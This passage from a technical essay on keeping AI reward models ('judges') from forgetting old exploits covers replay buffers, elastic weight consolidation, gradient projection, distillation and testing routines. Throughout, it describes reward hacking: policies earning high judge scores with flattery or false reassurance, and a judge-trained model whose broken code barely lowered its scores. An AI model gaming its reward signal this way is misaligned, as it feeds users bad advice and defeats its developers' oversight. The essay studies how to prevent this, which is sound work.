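In the experiment closest to judge retraining, Wu and Choudhury trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on 227 prompts that it should answer or refuse, including borderline ones such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes, they sampled one answer per prompt and adapted the judge to those answers. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than one trained against a fixed judge and did better on held-out prompts. The paper shows these results only as graphs. Deciding whether to refuse is also much simpler than weighing advice.

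Matching the judge's representations of old and new answers could hide a difference it needs to detect. Annotators rejected half the answers in the labelled comparisons. Suppose all of those rejected answers contain a false reassurance, but only 5 per cent of the policy's current answers do. The representations can match only if the judge stops registering false reassurance or confuses many honest answers with false ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related danger, that the model may align the two sources through a shortcut without transferring the concept that matters. They add that training the model against the critic can be unstable.

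### When an old exploit can return

Some failures are safe to forget. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fraud detector, which does not need to remember a technique that new security measures have made impossible. Similarly, a judge might not need to remember an exploit that relied on hidden formatting once a program strips that formatting from every answer. Flattery is less safe to forget, because the judge's low score may be the only thing preventing it.

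Policy training also explores, and it samples far more answers than annotators read. Suppose the policy still gives the false reassurance once in 10,000 answers. Annotators who read 2,000 answers will probably miss it, but a training stage with 100,000 samples will include about ten examples. If the judge has forgotten the exploit and scores it 1 point above the policy's other answers, training will reinforce it each time it appears. With a KL multiplier of 0.1, training to completion multiplies the odds of the false reassurance by $e^{10}$, raising its frequency from one answer in 10,000 to 69 per cent of answers.

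If the exploit still scores 1 point below the other answers, the same training makes it rarer, however wrong its score is. The two-weight judge, for example, ended up overrating the falsehood but ranking it second. Forgetting doesn't harm the policy as long as the judge keeps such a margin between the other answers and every version of the exploit that the policy might produce.

Resetting the policy to its original weights makes old failures more likely to return, because it also restores the policy's original behavior. Wolf and colleagues' latest-only judge handled this on average. A policy is less likely to return to old failures if it continues training from its latest weights, with a tight KL penalty measured from those weights.

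New prompts can bring back an exploit even if the policy hasn't changed. A policy that has stopped telling people their savings are safe may still tell a patient that a lump is nothing to worry about, if its training prompts included no medical questions. This is a minor concern for a policy with one narrow task, but a general assistant will get questions that its training prompts didn't cover.

Developers might also use the judge to filter training data, choose between another model's answers or screen a competitor's model. Failures that one policy has stopped producing may still appear in those outputs. Specialising is less risky for a judge that is used with a single policy and then retired.

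Finally, forgetting does less harm if developers check each policy before release. When an old exploit returns, they may lose only a round of work, but if every new policy goes straight to users, people will receive the bad advice before developers catch the exploit.

### Forgetting and revision

The old verdicts in the examples so far have been correct, but some old verdicts will be wrong. Suppose annotators in round 1 marked down an answer that asked the woman what she would do if she lost the money, because they thought the question seemed cold. In round 5, reviewers read what people in her position said a month after getting such advice, and most were glad to have been asked. A judge meant to predict approval after reflection should now score that answer higher, but a test that uses the round 1 labels would count the improvement as forgetting.

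*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes changes in a learner's inputs from changes in the function it should learn. Forgetting can happen when only the inputs change. For example, if the policy stops writing false reassurances, the judge's verdict on them can shift even though nobody has changed their mind. In a revision, the function changes because people change their view of which answer is better, and the judge's verdict should change too.

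The judge's scores look the same whether it has forgotten an old failure or learned a corrected label, so developers need a separate record. Whenever reviewers reverse a stored label, they can write down the old label, the new one, the reason and the kinds of answer it applies to. After retraining, developers compare the judge's changed verdicts with these entries.

Suppose a team keeps 500 old comparisons, and the old judge matches 400 of the original labels. Reviewers reverse 40 of those 400 labels and record why. The new judge matches 30 of the reversed labels. Among the other 460 comparisons, it gets 15 wrong that the old judge got right, and 5 right that the old judge got wrong.

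| Labels used for the test | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| original | 400 (80%) | 360 (72%) |
| revised | 360 (72%) | 380 (76%) |

The judge has got worse when scored against the original labels but has improved when scored against the revised ones. The record also divides the changes into 30 successful revisions, 10 revisions the judge hasn't learned yet, and 15 unexplained losses, which are the ones to investigate as possible forgetting.

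Reviewers' reason for changing a label matters as much as the new label because it limits how far the change should spread. If they write that a warm tone is no fault when the facts are right, the judge should raise its score for warm, accurate answers but not for warm, false ones. Developers can check this by writing new examples of both kinds and having the judge score them.

Reviewers should write the reason before they see the new judge's verdict, or they may invent a justification for whatever the judge now prefers. A recorded reason can still be bad. For example, hurried annotators might overturn a careful earlier decision. With both reasons on file, someone can compare them and restore the old verdict if it was better.

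## What preserves a judge's memory, and at what cost?

After reviewers decide which old verdicts should stand, developers have to keep later training from changing them. They can do this with stored comparisons, a record of the judge's earlier weights, or a frozen copy of an older judge.

| Method | What developers store | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| replay | old comparisons | verdicts on answers like the stored ones | rare failures go missing and labels become outdated |
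| gradient projection | old comparisons | average performance on a batch of them | verdicts on a small group of answers can still get worse |
| elastic weight consolidation | old weights and an importance for each | weights that mattered in earlier rounds | it resists useful changes, including corrections |
| distillation | an older judge and answers for it to score | that judge's verdicts, right or wrong | the new judge copies old mistakes |

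### Replay with reserved places

The simplest plan is to keep every comparison and retrain on all of them each round. Storage rarely prevents this. A million comparisons at 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes, while a judge with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Computing time grows faster than storage. If each round adds $n$ comparisons, retraining on everything for $k$ rounds means processing $nk(k+1)/2$ comparisons in total. With 2,000 new comparisons a round, that is 420,000 over 20 rounds, compared with 40,000 for a judge that trains only on the latest round's comparisons.

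Training each new judge on all the data so far can preserve accuracy on old data. Nie and colleagues tested four successive Meta chat judges, each trained this way, on the September comparisons from existing conversations. The judges scored 72.5, 71.5, 73.2 and 74.2 per cent. Across all the batches they tested, no judge fell more than 2 points below an earlier judge's accuracy on old data.

Developers who can't retrain on everything have to choose what to keep. A sliding window keeps only the most recent comparisons. Reservoir sampling, a method from 1985, keeps a uniform sample of everything seen so far. Once its buffer of $M$ comparisons is full, it stores the $n$th comparison to arrive with probability $M/n$, replacing a stored one at random. *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) gives pseudocode for the method.

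Uniform samples tend to lose rare cases. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) gives an example with 1,020 items in six equal classes and a buffer that holds 12, enough for two from each class. A uniform sample would miss at least one class about 56 per cent of the time. The problem is worse when the classes are unequal. In *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019), a digit-recognition network with a buffer of 300 uniformly sampled images had very low accuracy on tasks with few examples. Choosing the stored images more selectively improved average accuracy by up to 15 per cent.

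A judge's developers often know which failures they want to keep, so they can use the simpler method of reserving places in the buffer for each one. For example, a buffer with 1,000 places could have 600 for ordinary comparisons and 50 for each of eight known exploits.

1. When new labels arrive, the developers set aside some examples of each exploit for testing. These never enter the buffer.
2. They sort the rest. A comparison that shows a known exploit goes to that exploit's section, and every other comparison goes to the ordinary section.
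3. Each section fills up to its limit. After that, the $n$th comparison to reach a section gets a place with probability equal to the limit divided by $n$, and replaces a random one there.
4. When reviewers identify a new exploit, the developers open a section for it and search the full archive on disk for past examples. If there is no room, they lower the limit for every exploit and remove the excess at random.
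5. They build each training batch from fixed shares, such as half fresh comparisons, a quarter ordinary old ones, and a quarter exploits, with all eight exploits represented equally.
6. When reviewers change a label, the developers change it in the buffer too.

The next table compares the methods' average results after 20 rounds of 2,000 comparisons. All 100 examples of a common exploit came in round 1, and all 20 examples of a rarer one came in round 3.

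| Method | Ordinary round 1 comparisons kept, of 1,900 | Common exploit, of 100 | Rare exploit, of 20 | Chance of losing every rare example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sliding window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| uniform sampling | 48 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| reserved places | 29 | 50 | 20 | 0% |

Reserving places leaves fewer for ordinary comparisons, which may include failures that nobody has recognised yet. Those failures are slightly less likely to be kept than under uniform sampling.

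The fixed shares in step 5 matter because storing an example doesn't ensure that it influences training. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) explains that common classes dominate the updates when batches are unbalanced. If the developers simply mixed the buffer with 2,000 fresh comparisons, the rare exploit would make up 0.7 per cent of the data, compared with about 3 per cent under fixed shares. But fixed shares also repeat each of the exploit's 20 examples about six times for every pass through the fresh data, so the judge may start to memorise them.

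### What replay costs

Replaying old examples leaves less training time for new ones. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured this in a language model trained to memorise 3,000 facts in six successive tasks. When half of each task's training material came from earlier tasks, the model kept 84.8 per cent of its recall of the first task, against 19.3 per cent without replay. Yet at the end it recalled only 31.0 per cent of all the facts, compared with 12.6 per cent without replay and 61.2 per cent when it trained on all the facts together. A judge may do better because one rule can cover many comparisons, whereas a model has to memorise unrelated facts separately.

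Developers can save time by replaying old examples only when the judge starts to get worse on them. *Replay on Demand* (2026) does this for language models by tracking

$$\rho(x) = \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{start}}(x)$$

the rise in the model's loss on a stored example $x$ since training began. For a judge, $\ell$ would be the penalty on a stored comparison. The method substantially reduced forgetting compared with no replay, but it can respond only to forgetting that raises the loss on the stored data. If the buffer contains no false reassurances, the judge can forget about them without triggering any replay.

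Outdated labels are harder to manage than storage. If reviewers change their minds about a kind of answer but developers don't update the stored labels, the judge may train on equal numbers of old and new labels. The best Bradley-Terry fit is then a probability of 50 per cent, so the judge learns no preference for that kind of answer. Reserving places for old examples can make this worse. If the old label appears 125 times and the new one 25 times, the best fit is an 83 per cent preference for the outdated verdict.

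Nie and colleagues say their batches were compatible because they kept their annotation guidelines consistent and changed them as little as possible. Their good retention is therefore evidence that replay works when standards are stable. A team that often revises its standards would also have to pay people to review old labels.

### Adding the failures that a search finds

Replay can preserve only failures that someone has found. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues searched automatically for poor answers that a reward model scored highly. They added about 1,000 comparisons to the original preference data, each ranking an ordinary answer above a discovered failure. They then trained a new reward model from scratch on the combined data, searched it for failures, and added those to the training data alongside the first round's. After two rounds, the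 search no longer succeeded.

With real preference data, policies trained with the new reward models also kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary reward models. In a separate test with a gold reward model, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly, so most of the benefit was resistance to over-optimisation.

Adding about 1,000 comparisons worked best, and adding more made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the judge overfitted to the discovered failures because they were too alike. That is a reason to limit how many examples of each exploit a replay buffer holds.

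Searching took much more GPU time than retraining. Ordinary training took 224 GPU hours, including 32 for the 8-billion-parameter reward model, while the full procedure took 672. The paper's figures imply that the two searches took 384 of the extra 448 hours and the two new reward models took 64.

The failed final search shows that this method could no longer find mistakes, but some may have remained. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss poor answers that all its reward models rate highly. If these models all rated flattery highly, for example, a judge could withstand the search and still reward flattery.

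The result also leaves open how much the accumulated data contributed to the judge's memory. The researchers did not test a judge trained only on the second round's failures, and they trained each judge from scratch, so later training could not overwrite anything. They also measured the success of a new search rather than accuracy on the failures they had already found.

Examples of one judge's failures may not reveal another's. Failures found in one large public reward model transferred only weakly to others, and there was no transfer at all between two models from the same company. Developers who switch to a different base model therefore need to search for new failures as well as keep the old examples.

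### Elastic weight consolidation

Instead of replaying old comparisons, developers can make it costly to change the weights that old verdicts depend on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derive elastic weight consolidation from Bayes' rule. With old data $D_A$ and new data $D_B$,

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

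Everything the old data reveal about the weights $\theta$ is in the middle term. It is too complicated to compute for a large network, so the researchers replace it with a bell curve centred on the old weights, and treat each weight as independent of the others. Training then minimises the penalty on the new data plus the term that Liang and colleagues tried on their discriminator:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

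When the importance $F_i$ is large, the bell curve around the old value $\theta_i^*$ is narrow, so that weight can move only slightly and still fit the old data. Increasing $\lambda$ protects every weight more strongly.

The method let a network learn a series of digit tasks with scrambled pixels. Protecting all the weights equally kept the network from learning the second task properly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on ten Atari games, where a total score of 10 meant at least human performance on every game. Agents without the penalty never scored above 1, while agents with it learned several games. A replication under the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting on digit tasks, with slightly slower learning of new ones.

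The judge with two weights shows where the approximation fails. After round 1, its weights are (−0.4, −0.2) and it correctly scores the falsehood −1. The falsehood's features are (2, 1), so the importances under squared error are their squares, 4 and 1. If the developers now train on the accurate answer with $\lambda = 0.25$, they minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{0.25}{2}\left[4(w_1 + 0.4)^2 + (w_2 + 0.2)^2\right]$$

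The minimum is at (0.3, −0.2), where the falsehood scores 0.4 and the accurate answer 0.3. Without protection, they score 1.8 and 1. Protection therefore reduces the falsehood's lead from 0.8 to 0.1 but doesn't eliminate it. Raising $\lambda$ above one third ranks the accurate answer above the falsehood, but the accurate answer then scores less than 0.2, when its target is 1.

The independence assumption causes this. Raising the first weight increases the falsehood's score, and lowering the second can cancel the increase, but the formula charges for both changes. The full curvature matrix records how the weights interact:

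$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The full matrix gives a penalty proportional to $(2\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2)^2$, the squared change in the falsehood's score. The judge can therefore raise the first weight by 1.4 and lower the second by 2.8 without penalty, and so reach the exact solution of (1, −3). But for a judge with a billion parameters, the full matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries, while the simplified version stores two numbers for each weight. Large networks may suffer less from the simplification, since Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect them to have many good solutions, some close to the old weights.

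The method has other drawbacks. Computing the importances takes an extra pass through the training data, as *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* notes. In *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning*, old skills became harder to maintain as the number of tasks grew, because fewer weights could still change freely. *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* points out that elastic weight consolidation cannot discard outdated information. If reviewers reverse an old verdict, the penalty will hinder the correction just as it hinders forgetting.

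### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

Gradient projection looks at old comparisons during training and changes the direction of each update. *HPSv3++* (2026) uses it on a reward model that predicts which of two generated images people prefer. At each step, the researchers compute one gradient from new comparisons and another from old ones. If the two conflict, meaning their dot product is negative, they replace the new gradient with

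$$g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{old}}$$

For the two-weight judge, this almost reproduces the exact solution. With a step size of 0.01, the first step raises the falsehood's score from −1 to −0.972. Every later step is at right angles to the old gradient, so the falsehood's score stays at −0.972 while the accurate answer's score rises to 1.

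The image judge's old accuracy dropped only slightly, from 77.6 to 76.5 per cent. On pictures from a newer generator, its accuracy rose from 67.2 to 74.7 per cent for visual quality and from 67.4 to 79.8 per cent for how well the picture matched the prompt. *HPSv3++* doesn't compare these results with ordinary fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much the projection itself contributed.

The method used 285,000 old comparisons and an extra pass through the network at every step, so it saves neither storage nor computing time compared with replay. It also protects only the judge's average performance on a batch of old comparisons, so a step can make the judge worse on one rare exploit while improving it on everything else in the batch.

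### Learning from an older judge

Distillation trains a new model to reproduce an older one's outputs. For a judge, developers freeze the old version, give both versions the same pairs of answers, and penalise any difference between their predictions:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{A,B}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{old}}(A \succ B) \,\|\, P_{\text{new}}(A \succ B)\big) \right]$$

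The pairs used for distillation don't need human labels. Developers can use any answers they have saved, or run an old policy on new prompts and have the old judge score the results. Only the new judge has to run during policy training, so distillation takes less compute at that stage than the ensembles of old judges that Wolf and colleagues tested.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this kind of penalty on models that generate text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a hardware design language, and measured its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Penalising changes in its predictions on general text almost eliminated the forgetting. This worked equally well when the model generated the text itself. Training the model to predict other developers' text in the usual way made forgetting worse, possibly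 because the model had to learn an unfamiliar distribution.

A judge that outputs only a number can't generate its own examples, so its developers still need saved answers or an old policy. The experiments also showed that distillation can't add capacity to a model. Marek and colleagues trained small models on so much text that they had almost no capacity left, and those models could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English.

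The main danger of the penalty is that it preserves a judge's errors as well as its correct verdicts. The round 1 judge in the two-weight example was right to score the falsehood −1, but wrong to score the accurate answer −0.4. If the developers distil only its verdict on the falsehood, the new judge can also fit the accurate answer's new label of 1, reaching weights of (1, −3). If they distil both verdicts by squared error, and the old scores count equally with the new label, the accurate answer's score settles at 0.3, halfway between −0.4 and 1.

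Developers can avoid some of these errors by leaving out pairs where the old judge disagrees with a trusted label. They should also leave out any kind of answer on which reviewers have reversed an old verdict. But they can't tell which of the old judge's verdicts on unlabelled pairs are mistakes.

### A reward predictor that remembered

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, directly measured a reward predictor's memory in an agent that learned four small grid puzzles one after another. The agent's world model predicted what would happen next and how much reward each step would bring. Its actor chose the moves and learned from runs that the world model simulated. The agent kept every past experience for replay.

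To test the reward predictor, Nijjer subtracted its average prediction at steps that earned nothing from its average at steps that earned a reward. Nijjer then divided this difference at the end of training by its value just after the agent had learned the puzzle, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. On the puzzle that the actor forgot every time, the ratios in three runs were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01. Nijjer had predicted that the reward predictor would forget. The actor's scores on that puzzle fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6.

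The predictor also worked on episodes the actor produced after forgetting the puzzle. The difference in predicted reward was 0.87 on these episodes, compared with 0.90 on selected old ones, and the predictor gave no false reward to failed attempts.

These results support full replay for a judge whose weights continue training from round to round, a case that Wolf and colleagues did not test. They also show that a policy can get worse while its source of reward stays accurate. With the world model frozen, ordinary reinforcement learning did not restore the lost skill in any of the three runs, but training the actor to copy its best imagined attempts restored it in all three.

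But the study's findings apply only partly to value judges. A fixed rule rewarded reaching the goal in each grid puzzle, so there were no annotators to make mistakes or change their minds. The puzzles also looked different from one another, whereas a flattering lie can look much like a kind truth. The world model had only 17 million parameters, and its buffer had no size limit. The actor did train on predicted rewards, but the failed attempts in the test were not selected for their ability to fool the predictor.

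Protecting only part of a network may not prevent forgetting. When Nijjer froze the actor but kept training the world model that supplied its inputs, the actor's scores on the first puzzle fell to 0, 0 and 0.07. Freezing a judge's final scoring layer while retraining the language model beneath it could cause a similar failure.

### A routine for testing each new judge

Whichever remedy developers choose, they need to test every new judge on more than the latest comparisons. A practical routine has four parts.

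1. They test the judge on fixed examples of each known exploit, which they have kept out of training. Near-copies should stay on the same side of the split, since a judge could otherwise pass by recognising a reworded training example.
2. They test it on outputs from every past policy, including both ordinary answers and failures. Keeping the old policies as well as their answers lets developers try them on new prompts.
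3. They test it on outputs from other models and from people, which can reveal that the judge has become fitted to the current policy's quirks.
4. They have people compare fresh answers from the current policy, with extra attention to the answers the judge scores highest, because policy training will make those more common.

The number of examples limits what the first test can show. A judge that gets all 50 held-out examples of an exploit right could still have a true error rate of nearly 6 per cent on that exploit, at 95 per cent confidence.

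Developers should compare the old and new judges' verdicts on the same items, because averages can hide changes in opposite directions. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained language models on one set of human preferences after another. One model's average margin in favour of harmless answers fell from 0.925 after training on harmlessness to 0.707 after further training on helpfulness. Later training weakened some earlier preferences, left others unchanged and strengthened others, while the averages hid shifts among individual pairs of answers.

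Fixed tests also need better labels than training data does. Nie and colleagues had three annotators label the same comparisons. Training a judge on one randomly chosen label per comparison seemed to raise its accuracy only from 59.0 to 60.2 per cent when it was tested against labels chosen the same way. On comparisons where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8 to 71.0 per cent. Single labels were good enough for training but too noisy to measure the improvement. Testing only where annotators agree, however, leaves out the contested cases.

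### How a fixed test wears out

A test becomes less informative each time developers use it to make a decision. Suppose they train 20 judges, each with a true accuracy of 75 per cent, and test them all on the same 500 comparisons. The standard error of each score is about 1.9 points. If the judges' errors were independent, the highest score would average about 78.6 per cent. Developers who picked the judge with that score would overestimate its accuracy by about 3.6 points. Real judges share many errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

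Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench, a public test of reward models, both to choose which version of each reward model to keep during training and to report results. Adversarial training raised the RewardBench score from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. Because the test was also used to select the models, this small gain is less convincing as independent evidence that the judge kept its general accuracy.

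A held-out test also becomes less reliable if developers study each failure and collect training data to fix it, because the test examples then influence the training data even though they are never included in it. Suppose the judge misses a false claim that the woman's savings are safe in her brother's restaurant. After training on many similar claims about restaurants, it may pass the test but still approve the same claim about a friend's shop.

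Developers can slow overfitting to the fixed examples by dividing them into a working set and a sealed set. They test the judge on the working set after every round and on the sealed set only before a release. If a sealed example leads them to change the judge, they move it to the working set and write a replacement. Old examples can still reveal forgetting, but developers need new ones to test whether the judge's skill extends beyond the examples it has already seen.

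### When a high score hides damaged outputs

Developers sometimes skip these tests and watch the judge's scores for the policy instead. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) describes how badly this can go wrong. It repeated an evaluation of language models on 421 programming problems. A much larger language model judged the programs by reading them, not running them.

One of the models had been trained on rewards from such a judge. In the original evaluation, 0.42 per cent of its answers were invalid Python. In the repeat, 66.90 per cent were invalid, mostly because of an extra closing bracket. Yet the share of problems on which the judge would approve at least one of 32 answers fell only from 96.67 to 93.95 per cent. The next table compares this model's results in the repeat with those of the original model, before that training.

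| Measure | Original model | Model trained on a judge's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| invalid answers | 0.40% | 66.90% |
| judge approves a single answer | 84.12% | 68.10% |
| judge approves at least one of 128 | 97.15% | 96.44% |
| at least one of 128 passes the tests when run | 44.18% | 28.27% |

The judge approved 83.35 per cent of the trained model's valid answers and 60.56 per cent of its invalid ones. Its average approval rate therefore fell by only 16 points when most of the programs could not run. Allowing many attempts hid even that fall, because a single approval was enough. The pass rates in the last row are low partly because many prompts left out the function name that the tests expected, so some correct programs failed.

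Fetanat doesn't know what caused the damage. There were no complete records of the original model files and settings, so the cause could be the files, how the software loaded them, or something else. A second trained model showed similar damage, but both had gone through the same release process, so this is closer to one incident than two. The study therefore doesn't establish that the model had learned to exploit a judge, or that the judge had forgotten anything.

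A controlled test showed the judge's insensitivity more directly. Fetanat added an extra bracket to various shares of the original model's answers, up to about 60 per cent. The share of problems for which the judge approved at least one of 32 answers changed by no more than 0.24 points.

An automatic syntax check would have exposed the damage immediately, and Fetanat recommends reporting one alongside every judge's score. No such check exists for good advice, but developers can track simple properties of the policy's answers. Nie and colleagues tracked 12 measures, including refusals, lists and emojis. Emoji use spiked in the eleventh and twelfth versions, and the team later brought it down by changing its annotation guidelines and data. Developers can use a spike like that to choose which answers to show to people, though it doesn't prove that the answers have got worse.
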